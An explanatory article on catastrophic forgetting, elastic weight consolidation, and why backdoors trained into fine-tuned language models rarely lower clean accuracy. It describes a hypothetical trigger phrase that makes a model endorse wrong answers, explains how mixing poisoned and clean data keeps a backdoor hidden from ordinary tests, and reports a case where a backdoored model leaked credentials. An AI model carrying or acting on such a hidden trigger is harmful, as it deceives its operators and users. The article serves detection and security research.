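# Catastrophic forgetting and clean accuracy in backdoored, fine-tuned neural networks

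## Fine-tuning, forgetting and hidden triggers

Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of an earlier ability when a neural network trains on something new without the earlier data. Memory researchers described it in 1989. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone has trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Security researchers described backdoors in neural networks in 2017. Forgetting and backdoors together raise the question of whether fine-tuning a backdoor into a network makes the network worse at its ordinary work, and whether an ordinary test would show it.

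### Weights, loss and fine-tuning

A neural network is a long calculation with a great many adjustable numbers, most of them weights. Each layer multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds some constants, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the result on. The last layer produces a probability for each class in an image classifier, or for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) in a language model. Everything the network can do depends on these adjustable numbers, and they aren't divided into separate sets for subjects such as arithmetic and geography.

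Training sets a network's weights using examples with known right answers and a loss, which is a single number for how far the network's outputs are from those answers. The simplest network has one weight, w, and multiplies its input by w. If w is 3, the input is 2 and the right answer is 9, the output is 6 and a squared-error loss is (6 − 9)² = 9. The gradient, which is the slope of the loss with respect to w, is −12, so the loss falls as w rises. Gradient training changes w by a small amount in the direction that lowers the loss. With a step size of 0.05, w rises by 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 to 3.6, the output becomes 7.2 and the loss drops to 3.24. Real training repeats this step many times, adjusting millions or billions of weights at once and using a small batch of examples each time.

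The loss is computed only on the examples in the training data, so it doesn't rise when the model gets worse at an ability that none of those examples use.

Fine-tuning means training an already trained network further on new data. People do it because it takes less time and hardware than training from scratch. In *BadNets* (2017), the paper that first set out the backdoor problem for neural networks, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg report that training a large image network from scratch could take weeks on many processors, while adapting an existing one often took a few hours on a single graphics card. People who fine-tune a network may adjust every weight, only the last few layers, or a small set of extra weights added for the purpose. They usually then test the model on examples held out from training and measure the share it gets right.

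### Forgetting

In the classic demonstration of catastrophic forgetting, McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a small network on the 17 "ones" addition facts (1 + 1 up to 9 + 1, and 1 + 2 up to 1 + 9) until it had learned them thoroughly. They then trained it on the 17 "twos" facts and kept testing it on the ones. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the field's first decade, reports that correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within one to five learning trials on the twos. Five trials later they were at 1%, and by 15 trials the network got none right.

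The speed at which these networks forgot surprised researchers, who had expected new learning to disturb old learning only a little, as it does in humans. In a 1959 experiment by Barnes and Underwood, people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. They forgot the old pairs fairly gradually. McCloskey and Cohen also ran a version of that experiment on a network, which quickly forgot the old pairs.

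A year later, Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found much the same in networks that studied items one after another and were then tested on recognising them ("connectionist" is the older word for neural-network models). The networks quickly forgot well-learned items as they learned new ones. They also failed to get steadily better at distinguishing studied items from new ones as they learned more, and in some cases got worse. Ratcliff tried several modifications, including a model with some memory learned in advance, but none solved these problems.

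French attributed forgetting to the network's single set of shared weights, but that sharing also lets the network generalise to inputs it has not seen. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) gives the modern form of this explanation, that training on the second task changes weights that mattered for the first. A network that fails a test on the first task has not always lost the old knowledge entirely. French describes work by Hetherington and Seidenberg in which networks that seemed to have forgotten everything could often relearn it very fast. Later work showed that some forgetting is more complete than this.

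Large language models still forget, though the term is now used somewhat more loosely. *CapTrack* (2026), a study of how to evaluate forgetting in these models, uses it for any degradation of earlier knowledge during new training, abrupt or not. The amount lost varies widely. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on example answers cut scores for general abilities by 33.2 percentage points on average. In one case, after Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned for nutrition questions, the rate at which it acknowledged queries unrelated to food fell from 99.6% to 10.7%.

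Another fine-tune of Qwen3-8B lost hardly any of its general ability. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a model trained to write code in FORM, a language for symbolic algebra. It dropped 2.6 points on a broad knowledge test, 1.5 on school mathematics and 0.6 on programming. The last two drops amount to three problems out of 200 and one out of 164, so only the first deserves much attention. The paper credits its method, which trained about 0.5% of the parameters. That may well be right, but the two projects also used different data and tests, so comparing them cannot establish the cause.

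The obvious protection against forgetting is to mix the old training data back in. This is hard for most modern language models because their developers withhold some or all of the original data, as *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) points out. So people who download a model and adapt it normally train "without the earlier data", as in the definition.

### A model with a hidden phrase

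In a hypothetical example, a company fine-tunes a small language model to answer geography questions. Users often include a guess, such as "What is the capital of Kenya? I think it is Mombasa." The model answers Nairobi because its training rewarded the right answer whatever the user guessed. But someone has tampered with part of the training data, so when the prompt begins with "Copper lantern", the model answers Mombasa. The phrase makes it agree with any other wrong guess too.

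"Copper lantern" is the trigger, the agreeing is the hidden behaviour, and together they make up the backdoor. A clean input is any input without the trigger, so the plain question about Kenya is clean even though it contains a wrong guess.

Clean accuracy is the share of clean test inputs that the model handles correctly. If the company tries 500 ordinary questions and gets 440 right answers, clean accuracy is 88%. Attack success rate is the share of triggered test inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears. If somebody who knows the phrase puts it in front of 500 questions, each with a wrong suggestion, and the model goes along with the suggestion in 490 of them, the attack success rate is 98%. The two scores come from different inputs, and neither can be calculated from the other.

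Anyone with a set of questions and answers can measure clean accuracy, but measuring attack success rate requires the trigger, which the person who has just received the model doesn't have.

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) fine-tuned small open language models to answer capital-city questions and to agree with the user's wrong suggestion after a set phrase. Clean accuracy was about 0.88, and Khilar describes a working backdoor as having an attack success rate near 1.00.

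Older definitions are narrower because they come from work on classifiers. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines backdoor poisoning as an attack that makes a model misclassify samples containing the trigger. *LoRA as Oracle* (2026), a paper on backdoor detection, counts an attack as successful when a triggered input receives the label the attacker chose. A label is easy to check, but a language model's hidden behaviour could be almost anything the model can write, so the tester has to decide in advance what counts as an instance of it.

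### Why the forgetting results suggest an easy test

The addition example suggests that the company might be able to detect tampering in the geography model without guessing the phrase. Whoever installed the phrase had to train the model on a second behaviour, which changed shared weights. If the model's correct answers depended on some of those weights, its accuracy should have dropped, as it did on the ones facts when the network was trained on the twos. A test set of ordinary questions would then show the damage.

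If anything, the geography model looks like a worse case for forgetting than the sums, because the ones and the twos were mostly different problems. Here the same question and the same wrong guess should produce Nairobi in one case and Mombasa in the other, depending only on two words at the front. French had argued that forgetting comes largely from overlap between the network's internal representations of old and new material, and these two tasks are very similar on the surface.

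Khilar's backdoored models still answered clean questions about as accurately as usual. Learning the triggered behaviour could cause catastrophic forgetting if it came after the clean training and included no clean examples, but the triggered examples are usually mixed with a much larger number of ordinary ones.

Some backdoors may still reduce clean accuracy. Khilar remarks that a backdoor that wrecked clean accuracy would be useless to an attacker, since the owner would notice. Researchers who build backdoors have the same reason to prefer ones that preserve clean accuracy. Published examples show that a network can have both a working backdoor and normal clean accuracy, but because of this preference they are a poor guide to how often a careless attempt does visible harm.

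### Who has to deal with this

Anyone who runs a model that somebody else fine-tuned is in the company's position. In 2017, Gu and colleagues considered two such people, a customer who pays an outside firm to train a model and a user who downloads a trained model and adapts it. The second group has become very large. Hugging Face (2026), which runs the main public site for sharing models, counted more than 2 million public models at the end of 2025 and over 113,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen family alone. Fortune (2026) reported that by August Alibaba put the number of Qwen derivatives above 300,000, though the company may count them differently.

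About half the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 total downloads, so it would be unwise to assume that an earlier user has checked an obscure fine-tune.

Developers who do their own fine-tuning instead of using other people's fine-tuned models avoid only part of the problem. They can still train a backdoor into their model without knowing it, because the data often comes from strangers. Hugging Face hosts more than 500,000 public datasets, and NIST warns that an attacker with modest funds could control a fraction of the public data used for training.

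Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes how the security firm ProjectDiscovery put a backdoor into an open Qwen model using a public dataset and a rented processor. When the firm ran the model as a coding assistant and the trigger appeared, the model disclosed the project's credentials.

### Two questions that need separate answers

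A person testing a fine-tuned model may want to know whether it has kept its ordinary performance and whether it contains a hidden behaviour. These two questions are easy to confuse, partly because "the model passed its tests" sounds like an answer to both.

Gu and colleagues formally defined the customer's check. The customer holds back a private set of examples and accepts the model if its accuracy on them reaches a target, which might come from a contract, experience of the task, or a simpler model the customer trained in-house. This is a sensible way to test whether the model does its job. But the attacker in the same paper aims both to pass this test and to make the model behave differently on inputs with the trigger. A private set of ordinary examples will almost never contain the trigger, so the test is unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

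NIST distinguishes backdoors from what it calls availability poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts training data to make the whole model worse. Standard performance measures usually catch availability poisoning because the damage is large and affects all inputs. A backdoor harms performance on a small set of inputs and can leave performance on the rest unchanged.

People can also mistake ordinary forgetting for a backdoor. The nutrition fine-tune of Qwen3-8B lost nearly all of one general ability, and ordinary fine-tuning is enough to explain the loss. Anyone who took a drop in performance as the sign of a backdoor would suspect that model and clear Khilar's. In guidance summarised by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA tell organisations to establish where a model file came from before they study what it does: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only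 how it behaves." Clean tests don't fully establish behaviour either, since the 500 clean questions show how the geography model behaves only when nobody types "Copper lantern".

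## How Kirkpatrick and colleagues explained and reduced forgetting

Kirkpatrick and colleagues, nearly all of them at the AI company DeepMind, released their paper on forgetting in 2016 and published it in the journal PNAS in 2017. They explain why networks forget, introduce a method for reducing forgetting called elastic weight consolidation (EWC), and test it on handwritten digits and video games. The explanation is directly relevant to backdoors. EWC is less obviously relevant, since neither ordinary fine-tuning nor a backdoor requires it, but it estimates how much an old ability depends on each weight, and the paper's tests show where that estimate is wrong.

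### Why plain training overwrites task A

A network that learns task A and then trains on task B, with no more task A data, may forget task A. Kirkpatrick and colleagues say this happens because training on task B changes weights that matter for task A.

They add that forgetting does not occur when training interleaves data from all the tasks, because training then adjusts the weights for every task together. Other researchers had already trained single networks to play several Atari games this way. Kirkpatrick and colleagues wanted an alternative because interleaving would require a system that keeps learning new tasks to store and replay more old data as the number of tasks grows. This is a serious burden for such a system, but a small one for someone assembling a single fine-tuning dataset, who can include whatever data they like.

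They also expect a good solution to task B to lie close to the network's existing solution to task A. Modern networks are over-parameterised, meaning that they have many more weights than the task requires. Many different settings of the weights therefore perform equally well on task B, and one of them is probably close to the task A solution. The paper cites older theory for the claim that different settings can perform equally well, but it doesn't measure how close the nearest task B solution is, so its experiments support the expectation only indirectly. If the expectation is right, plain training destroys performance on task A even though a much less harmful solution to task B was nearby.

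Both points apply to backdoors. Someone who mixes triggered examples with clean ones is interleaving two tasks, and a large network has enough capacity to learn a rare extra behaviour.

The idea for EWC came from neuroscience. When a mouse learns a new skill, some connections between its neurons strengthen and stay enlarged while it learns other things. If experimenters erase those connections, the mouse loses the skill. EWC protects a network's earlier learning in a similar way, by making the weights that matter most to task A harder to change.

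### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

The derivation treats training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. Write θ for the full list of weights, and D_A and D_B for the two datasets. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, then gives:

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B | D_A)

The left side is the log probability of the weights given both datasets, which is what training on everything at once would maximise. On the right, log p(D_B | θ) is just the task B loss with its sign reversed, and log p(θ | D_A) measures how probable the weights were after task A alone. The last term doesn't contain θ, so it has no influence on which weights come out best. (Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, points out that the original paper has log p(D_B) in that place, a slip that makes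 no difference to the method.)

So p(θ | D_A) contains everything about task A that matters for learning task B. Anyone who could write it down could throw the task A data away. Nobody can do that exactly for a large network, so Kirkpatrick and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which replaces a complicated probability distribution with a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on its peak. The peak here is θ*_A, the weights at the end of training on task A. The slope there is zero, so near the peak the curvature does most of the work:

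−log p(θ | D_A) ≈ ½ (θ − θ*_A)ᵀ H (θ − θ*_A) + constant

H is a square table of the loss's second derivatives, with a row and a column for every weight. Its diagonal entries measure how sharply the loss curves when one weight changes alone, and the others measure how pairs of weights interact.

That table is far too big to use. The digit network described below has roughly 478,000 adjustable numbers, so its table would have about 229 billion entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal and estimates each diagonal entry with a quantity called the Fisher information, F_i. Strictly, the derivation multiplies F_i by the number of task A examples, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues put an adjustable constant, λ, in place of that number. The loss that EWC minimises while learning task B is therefore:

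L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

L_B is the ordinary task B loss, and the sum runs over all the weights. The paper compares the penalty to a set of springs, one per weight, each pulling its weight back towards the old value. A weight with a large F_i has a stiff spring, and one with an F_i near zero can move almost freely. A higher λ stiffens every spring, which favours the old task over the new one.

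### What the Fisher information measures

Fisher information measures how strongly a model's output probabilities respond to a small change in a weight. Van de Ven (2025), in *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, sets out the exact calculation. Take an input x from task A and draw an answer y at random according to the model's own probabilities. Find the slope of the log probability of that answer with respect to the weight, and square it. Then average over many inputs and answers:

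F_i = average of (∂ log p(y | x) / ∂θ_i)², evaluated at θ*_A

For example, suppose a classifier has a single weight w, its input is always 1, and it answers "yes" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)). The slope of the log probability with respect to w is 1 − p for "yes" and −p for "no". The Fisher information is the average of the squared slopes, weighted by the probability of each answer, so it equals p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). This is 0.25 when the model is undecided (p = 0.5) but only about 0.01 when it is 99% sure, because a small change in w then barely changes the probability.

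Kirkpatrick and colleagues chose this quantity for three properties. Near a minimum, it matches the second derivative of the loss, which the derivation requires. It needs only first derivatives, which are easy to compute even in a large model. It also can't make the penalty negative, so EWC never favors moving a weight away from its old value.

They did not explain how they computed it, though, and they released no official code. Van de Ven found several versions in use and compared five of them on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, which he split into five tasks of two classes each. Average accuracy after the last task was 69.5% without EWC, 84.9% with the exact calculation, and between 83.3% and 83.8% with the faster approximations to the squared slopes. On a similar split of handwritten digits, the versions reached almost the same best accuracy, but one needed a λ orders of magnitude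 larger than another. A λ copied from another paper may therefore be badly wrong.

Van de Ven also ran the exact calculation on only 500 examples and still got 84.6%. EWC needs task A data only once, to calculate the importances, so a person who has downloaded a model without its training data might be able to use EWC with a few hundred suitable examples. However, Van de Ven's 500 examples came from the real training set, which such a person doesn't have.

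### A network with two weights

A made-up network with two weights, θ1 and θ2, illustrates the whole argument. Task A has its best solution at (1, 1), with importances of 10 for θ1 and 0.1 for θ2, so its loss is ½[10(θ1 − 1)² + 0.1(θ2 − 1)²]. Task B has the loss ½(θ1 + θ2 − 4)², which is zero whenever the two weights add up to 4. The network has learned task A and now trains on task B.

| Training on task B | θ1 | θ2 | Loss on A | Loss on B |
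|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet begun | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Plain training | 2 | 2 | 5.05 | 0 |
| Uniform penalty of 5.05 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.41 | 1.03 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | 1.02 | 2.80 | 0.16 | 0.016 |

The slope of the task B loss is the same for both weights, so plain training raises them equally and stops at (2, 2). That solves task B perfectly but ruins task A, almost entirely because θ1 has moved. As in the over-parameterisation argument, task B has infinitely many solutions because it sets only one condition on two weights. The point (1.02, 2.98) also solves task B perfectly, but with a task A loss of only 0.20.

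A uniform penalty attaches the same spring to both weights, here with a stiffness of 5.05, the average of 10 and 0.1. It protects task A fairly well but leaves task B half learned. No single stiffness matches EWC on both tasks. A uniform penalty strong enough to match EWC's task A loss of 0.16 leaves a task B loss of 1.34, and one weak enough to match EWC on task B raises the task A loss to about 4.2. EWC does well on both because it holds θ1 nearly still and lets θ2 move.

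Raising λ to 10 lowers the task A loss to 0.05 but raises the task B loss to about 0.5.

The example is favorable to EWC because the task A loss is exactly a parabola with no interaction between the weights. With λ = 1, the penalty is therefore identical to the task A loss, and EWC gives the same result as training on both tasks together. In a real network, the penalty resembles the task A loss only near θ*_A, and only to the extent that interactions between the weights can be ignored.

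### Handwritten digits in shuffled order

Kirkpatrick and colleagues ran their main test on MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. For each new task, they chose a random order and rearranged the pixels of every image in that order, keeping the labels the same. A shuffled 7 looks like noise to a person, but every shuffle is equally hard for a fully connected network to learn because its architecture does not encode which pixels are neighbours. They trained such a network, with two hidden layers of 400 units, on three shuffles in turn, making 20 passes through each dataset and never returning to an earlier one.

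With plain training, accuracy on the first shuffle dropped once training on the second began, and it kept dropping with further training and new tasks. A uniform penalty greatly slowed the decline, but the network then could not learn the second task properly, much as in the two-weight example. With EWC, the network learned the new shuffles well and kept its performance on the old ones.

They also compared EWC with dropout over a longer sequence of tasks. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training, and earlier researchers had used it to reduce forgetting with reasonable results, but on no more than two shuffles. To give dropout a fair chance, Kirkpatrick and colleagues tried 50 random combinations of settings, with layers of up to 2,000 units. They also stopped training on a task once error across all the shuffles seen so far had risen for more than five steps in a row. Dropout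 still fell behind EWC as tasks accumulated, while EWC's error rate grew only modestly.

The journal version adds a simpler test that shows where EWC stops working. Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a linear network with 1,000 weights to memorise random patterns one after another. Up to about 1,000 patterns, the network forgot the first pattern slowly with or without EWC. Beyond that, it forgot the first pattern exponentially fast under plain training but not under EWC. However, once the patterns exceeded the network's capacity, EWC retained a smaller share of them than plain training did. EWC's penalties for changing weights only ever increase, so a full network can no longer learn new patterns. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not see this in their more realistic tests, probably because those networks were well under capacity.

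### Which weights the tasks shared

A network that handles two tasks might use separate weights for each or share them. Kirkpatrick and colleagues investigated this by comparing the two tasks' Fisher information in each layer of a network with six hidden layers of 100 units.

They scaled each task's Fisher values to add up to 1 and computed an overlap score between 0 and 1. With only the diagonal values, the score is the square root of the product of each weight's two scaled importances, summed over all weights. A score of 0 means the tasks depend on entirely different weights, and 1 means the importances are proportional. Two tasks with importances of (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) before scaling would score about 0.2.

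In one condition, the tasks differed only in an 8 × 8 square of shuffled pixels in the middle of the image, or 64 of its 784 pixels, and the overlap was high in every layer. In the other, the shuffled square measured 26 × 26 and covered most of the image. The overlap was then much lower in the early layers, but the layers nearest the output still served both tasks. Kirkpatrick and colleagues attribute this to the shuffling, which made the inputs very different but left the ten possible answers the same.

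So the tasks shared parts of the network instead of each using a separate part. How much they shared depended on how similar they were and on the depth of the layer.

### Ten Atari games

The video-game test was much harder. Kirkpatrick and colleagues took 19 Atari games that a network could learn to play at human level when trained on one game alone. They randomly drew ten sets of ten games from these and ran each set four times. In each run, a single network played the ten games in long blocks, in random order, sometimes returning to an earlier game. They tested it on all ten games at regular intervals without letting it learn from the tests.

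Each game was scored from 0, for play no better than random, to 1, for play at human level or above, so the best possible total across the ten games was 10. Capping each score at 1 prevented a very high score in one game from masking the loss of another. With plain training, the network never learned to play more than one game, and its total stayed below 1. It learned several games with EWC, but scored lower in total than ten networks trained separately.

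Besides EWC, the agent in this experiment had the help of a small set of parameters reserved for each game, a separate store of recent experience for each game, and a module that worked out which game it was playing. Telling the agent which game it was playing, instead of leaving this to the module, improved its score only modestly. The scores with and without EWC began to separate when the network returned to games that EWC had been protecting, which suggests that the penalty itself mattered.

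### Weights that looked irrelevant and weren't

To find out why EWC performed worse than ten separate networks, Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested whether the Fisher information identified the weights that mattered. They trained a network on a single game, added random noise to its weights and measured how far its score fell. They distributed the noise in three ways. In the first, they spread it evenly over all the weights. In the second, they added more noise to weights with low Fisher values, which imitates the changes that EWC allows. In the third, they confined the noise to directions in which, according to the Fisher information, changing the weights would not affect the output.

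Noise weighted towards parameters with low Fisher information harmed the network less than evenly spread noise, whichever game it had learned, so the Fisher information is a useful guide to a parameter's importance. But noise confined to supposedly irrelevant directions did as much harm as the noise weighted towards low Fisher values, when it should have done none.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues concluded that their method treated certain weights as unimportant with too much certainty, and that its main limitation was probably that it "under-estimates parameter uncertainty". The phrase is a little confusing, because a low Fisher value already implies that a wide range of values for the weight would work. They presumably mean that measuring a weight's importance once, at one point, leaves more doubt about that importance than the method allows for.

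This can happen in at least two ways. First, the Fisher information describes the effect of very small changes. In many networks a unit outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, so a weight feeding an inactive unit has a slope of zero, even though a large enough change to that weight would switch the unit on. Second, keeping only the diagonal discards the interactions between weights. In the two-weight network, task B depends on the sum of the weights, and the diagonal gives each an importance of 1. Starting from a perfect solution, the estimated increase in task B's loss is 1 whether both weights are raised by 1 or one is raised and the other lowered by 1. The loss actually rises by 2 in the first case and doesn't change in the second.

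The most common version of the calculation introduces another error, because it uses the slope for the correct label only, instead of slopes for answers drawn from the model's own probabilities. In the one-weight classifier at 99% confidence, this gives 0.01² = 0.0001, about a hundredth of the true Fisher information. *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning* (Liu and Chang, 2026) shows that the same underestimate occurs in the last layer of an image classifier, because the slopes for every class shrink towards zero when the model is confidently right. People calculate importances at the end of training, when many examples are in this state, so the weights behind the best-learned answers can get hardly any protection.

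To fix this, they reverse the sign of the model's raw output scores while calculating the importances, so that confident correct answers produce large slopes. They tested this correction on a model that learned four image-and-text tasks in turn. One task was to judge statements about pairs of photographs, where guessing would get half right. By the end of the sequence, accuracy on that task fell from 72.9% to 52.1% with ordinary EWC, but only to 66.5% with the correction.

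Some of Liu and Chang's other gains seem inflated. In the most extreme image-classification comparison, ordinary EWC scored 5.8% and the corrected version scored 58.9%. They ran these tests with PyCIL, one of several software libraries that, according to van de Ven, add up the slopes for a whole batch of examples before squaring them. This method is cruder than squaring each example's slopes separately, and it works best with a very different λ, so better tuning of ordinary EWC might have narrowed the gap.

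Wiest (2026), in *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, traces the problem to a more general cause. The label-only version weights each old example by the square of its output slope, so well-learned examples have little influence and corrupted examples with a high loss can dominate. Dividing out this weighting raised accuracy on one image benchmark by 2.0 percentage points over EWC (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 3.1). This gain is much smaller than Liu and Chang's, but it probably better indicates how much the flaw reduces accuracy when the researcher has tuned both methods carefully.

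EWC's success at reducing forgetting doesn't show that its importances are accurate either. Kutalev (2022), in *Correlation of the importances of neural network weights calculated by modern methods*, compared four ways of scoring weights in a small network that learned ten shuffles of MNIST. Scores from three of the methods, including the Fisher information, had correlations above 0.75 with one another. The fourth method scored each weight by the total signal that had passed through it. Its scores correlated with the others at about 0.6 in the input layer and negatively in the output layer, yet earlier work had found that it prevented forgetting about as well. Kutalev leaves the reason as an open question.

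A high Fisher value for a weight in a suspect model is decent evidence that clean performance depends on that weight, but a value near zero is poor evidence that it doesn't.

### Huszár's objection about a third task

The derivation covers two tasks. For a third, Kirkpatrick and colleagues wrote that EWC would keep the weights close to the solutions for both earlier tasks, using either two penalties or one combined penalty. Huszár objected that this counts the first task twice. The network learned task B under a penalty that pulled its weights towards the task A solution, so the task B solution already reflects task A's data. Another penalty centred on the task A solution counts that data again.

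A single weight is enough to show the effect. Suppose its best value is 0 for task A, 3 for task B and 6 for task C, and all three tasks matter equally. Training on all three together would set the weight to their average, 3. With EWC, the weight goes to 0 for task A and then to 1.5 for task B, halfway between 0 and 3. If training on task C includes one penalty centred on 0 and another centred on 1.5, the weight ends at 2.5, too close to task A's best value. Huszár's alternative uses a single penalty centred on the latest solution, 1.5, with the importances of both earlier tasks added together, and the weight ends at 3, as it would in joint training.

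Huszár's version also needs less memory, because it stores one set of old weights and one running total of importances however many tasks there have been. He admitted that the bias might never show up in experiments, since a researcher who tunes λ for each task can cancel it without noticing. In his letter to PNAS making the argument, *Note on the quadratic penalties in elastic weight consolidation* (Huszár, 2018), he still called the original method remarkably effective.

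Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2018) defended their penalty in *Reply to Huszár*, whose full title describes the EWC penalty as "empirically valid". They wrote that their earlier work had shown that a quadratic penalty can reduce forgetting. Given the evidence that EWC underestimates importances, some double-counting of the oldest data might even be useful.

*Progress & Compress* (Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues, 2018), written by a team that included three of the original authors, partly supported each side. The team adopted Huszár's single penalty because storing a separate one for every task takes too much memory, and warned that accumulated penalties can leave a network too constrained to learn anything new. But they also noted that Huszár had not tested his version on neural networks, and showed that moving the centre to the latest solution does make the network remember older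 tasks less well. Their own version deliberately lets the importance values from older tasks fade.

None of this affects the two-task case, where Huszár agreed that the derivation holds. A single round of fine-tuning an existing model is a two-task case.

### A replication in 2025

Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), at the Swiss university EPFL, repeated the digit experiments in a paper with the same title as the original. They used the same network size but had to guess some settings that the original left out. They added a second benchmark, in which each task rotates the digits by a different angle instead of shuffling the pixels.

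In the replication, EWC again reduced forgetting, most clearly on the first task, though it sometimes made later tasks slightly harder to learn. The replicators did not reach the original accuracy. They suggest that different settings or limited computing power may be the reason. They also wonder whether the near-perfect original results depended on undisclosed training tricks, which is hard to check without the original code.

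The replication has its own weakness, because its three-task comparison used momentum for plain training and the uniform penalty but not for EWC. Momentum carries part of each weight change over into the next one, and at the setting used, it makes steps in a consistent direction about two and a half times as large. Some of EWC's advantage may therefore have come from taking smaller steps.

Loke and colleagues also had trouble with the original early-stopping rule. The rule monitors error on all the tasks so far, and forgetting raises that error, so training on most tasks stopped after only about two effective passes through the data. They then repeated the ten-task comparison with a fixed ten passes per task. With shuffled digits, EWC was clearly better than plain training on the first task, but its average over all the tasks was close to that of plain training, which had not forgotten very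 much. With rotated digits, EWC was better on both measures.

Forgetting also depended on how different the tasks were. The networks forgot more with rotations of 0°, 40° and 90° than with shuffled pixels. They forgot much less with rotations of 0°, 10° and 20°. A digit turned by 10° looks nearly the same and keeps its label, so the same weights can serve both tasks.

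## Why a rare trigger need not lower clean accuracy

Someone who adds a backdoor usually leaves most of the training data unchanged, so the network keeps training on its ordinary task while it learns the trigger. This removes the main cause of forgetting. Any remaining loss of clean accuracy depends on how often the trigger appears in ordinary inputs and how well the network can separate its response to the trigger from its normal behaviour.

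### Mixed and triggered-only training

Suppose a fraction ρ of the training examples carry the trigger and the rest are clean, so that ρ is the poison rate. The training loss is then a weighted average:

L(θ) = (1 − ρ) L_clean(θ) + ρ L_trig(θ)

Let θ0 be the weights with the lowest clean loss and θ1 the weights with the lowest mixed loss. Since θ1 does at least as well as θ0 on the mixture, rearranging gives:

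L_clean(θ1) − L_clean(θ0) ≤ [ρ/(1 − ρ)] × [L_trig(θ0) − L_trig(θ1)]

At a poison rate of 1%, ρ/(1 − ρ) is about 0.0101, so minimizing the training loss allows one extra unit of clean loss only if the loss on triggered examples falls by at least 99 units. If the loss counts errors, the triggered loss can't fall by more than 1, so the clean error on the training data rises by at most 1.01 percentage points, whatever the trigger is. Networks normally train on a logarithmic loss, which has no maximum, but the allowed rise in clean loss is still small. If the clean model gives the attacker's answer a probability of 0.001, its loss on a triggered example is about 6.9, and the average clean loss can rise by at most 0.07.

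This is the worst case, for a network that can't fit both clean and triggered examples. If some setting of the weights reaches the lowest possible loss on each, the clean loss needn't rise. The argument assumes that training finds the minimum, and it covers only the training examples.

With only triggered examples, ρ is 1 and the limit disappears. A model with two weights shows the difference. Its output is w for an ordinary input and w + v for an input with the trigger. The correct output is 1, but the attacker wants −1 when the trigger is present. The loss is half the squared error. The model starts out trained on clean data, with w = 1 and v = 0.

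| Training | w | v | Output without trigger | Output with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Then triggered examples only | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Then a mixture of both | 1 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

Triggered-only training lowers both weights equally, because both contribute equally to the output on every example. It stops when they add up to −1, and by then the clean output has fallen to 0, halfway to the wrong answer. In the mixture, the clean examples push w back up, so the change in the triggered output comes from v. At a poison rate of 1% and with small steps, w dips to about 0.98 and then recovers.

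The geography model would have the same problem. If every new example began with "Copper lantern", the data would not show that the phrase mattered, because a model that agreed with every guess, with or without the phrase, would fit the examples perfectly. Clean examples, which omit the phrase and pair a wrong guess with the right answer, rule that solution out.

Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, prove something similar for linear classifiers, which add up weighted inputs and choose a class by the sign of the total. At the weights that are best for clean data, the slope of the clean loss is zero, so the next training step depends only on the triggered examples. If the trigger lies at right angles to the direction that separates the two clean classes, that step makes the weights align less with that direction, however strong the trigger is. Clean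 examples start to counteract this change as soon as the weights have moved, but only mixed training includes them. The paper's experiments all use mixed data, so they don't measure how much damage triggered-only training would do.

Mixing in clean examples protects only the abilities those examples use. If the geography data contain no French, the model may lose some of its French, whether or not any of the examples include the trigger phrase.

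### The cost of an ideal switch

Suppose that training has worked perfectly, so that the backdoored classifier g gives the attacker's target label whenever the trigger is present and otherwise gives the same answer as the original classifier f.

By definition, a clean input contains no trigger, so a backdoor that activates only on the trigger doesn't lower accuracy on clean inputs. In practice, a "clean" test set consists of ordinary inputs that nobody has tampered with. A few of them may contain the trigger by chance and activate the backdoor, and a tester who doesn't know the trigger can't remove them.

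An error by g is either an error that f makes on an input without the trigger, or a triggered input whose true label isn't the target. These two cases can't overlap, so:

error of g = P(no trigger and f is wrong) + P(trigger and label is not the target)

The first term can't be larger than the total error of f. Therefore:

error of g ≤ error of f + P(trigger and label is not the target)

Suppose the trigger occurs in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary inputs, and 90% of those inputs have a label other than the target. The trigger can then add at most 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.00009 to the error rate, or 0.009 percentage points. On a 500-question test, that is at most 0.045 extra mistakes on average, or about one in every 22 tests. If the trigger occurs in 3% of ordinary inputs, the limit is 2.7 percentage points, or 13.5 extra mistakes in 500 questions.

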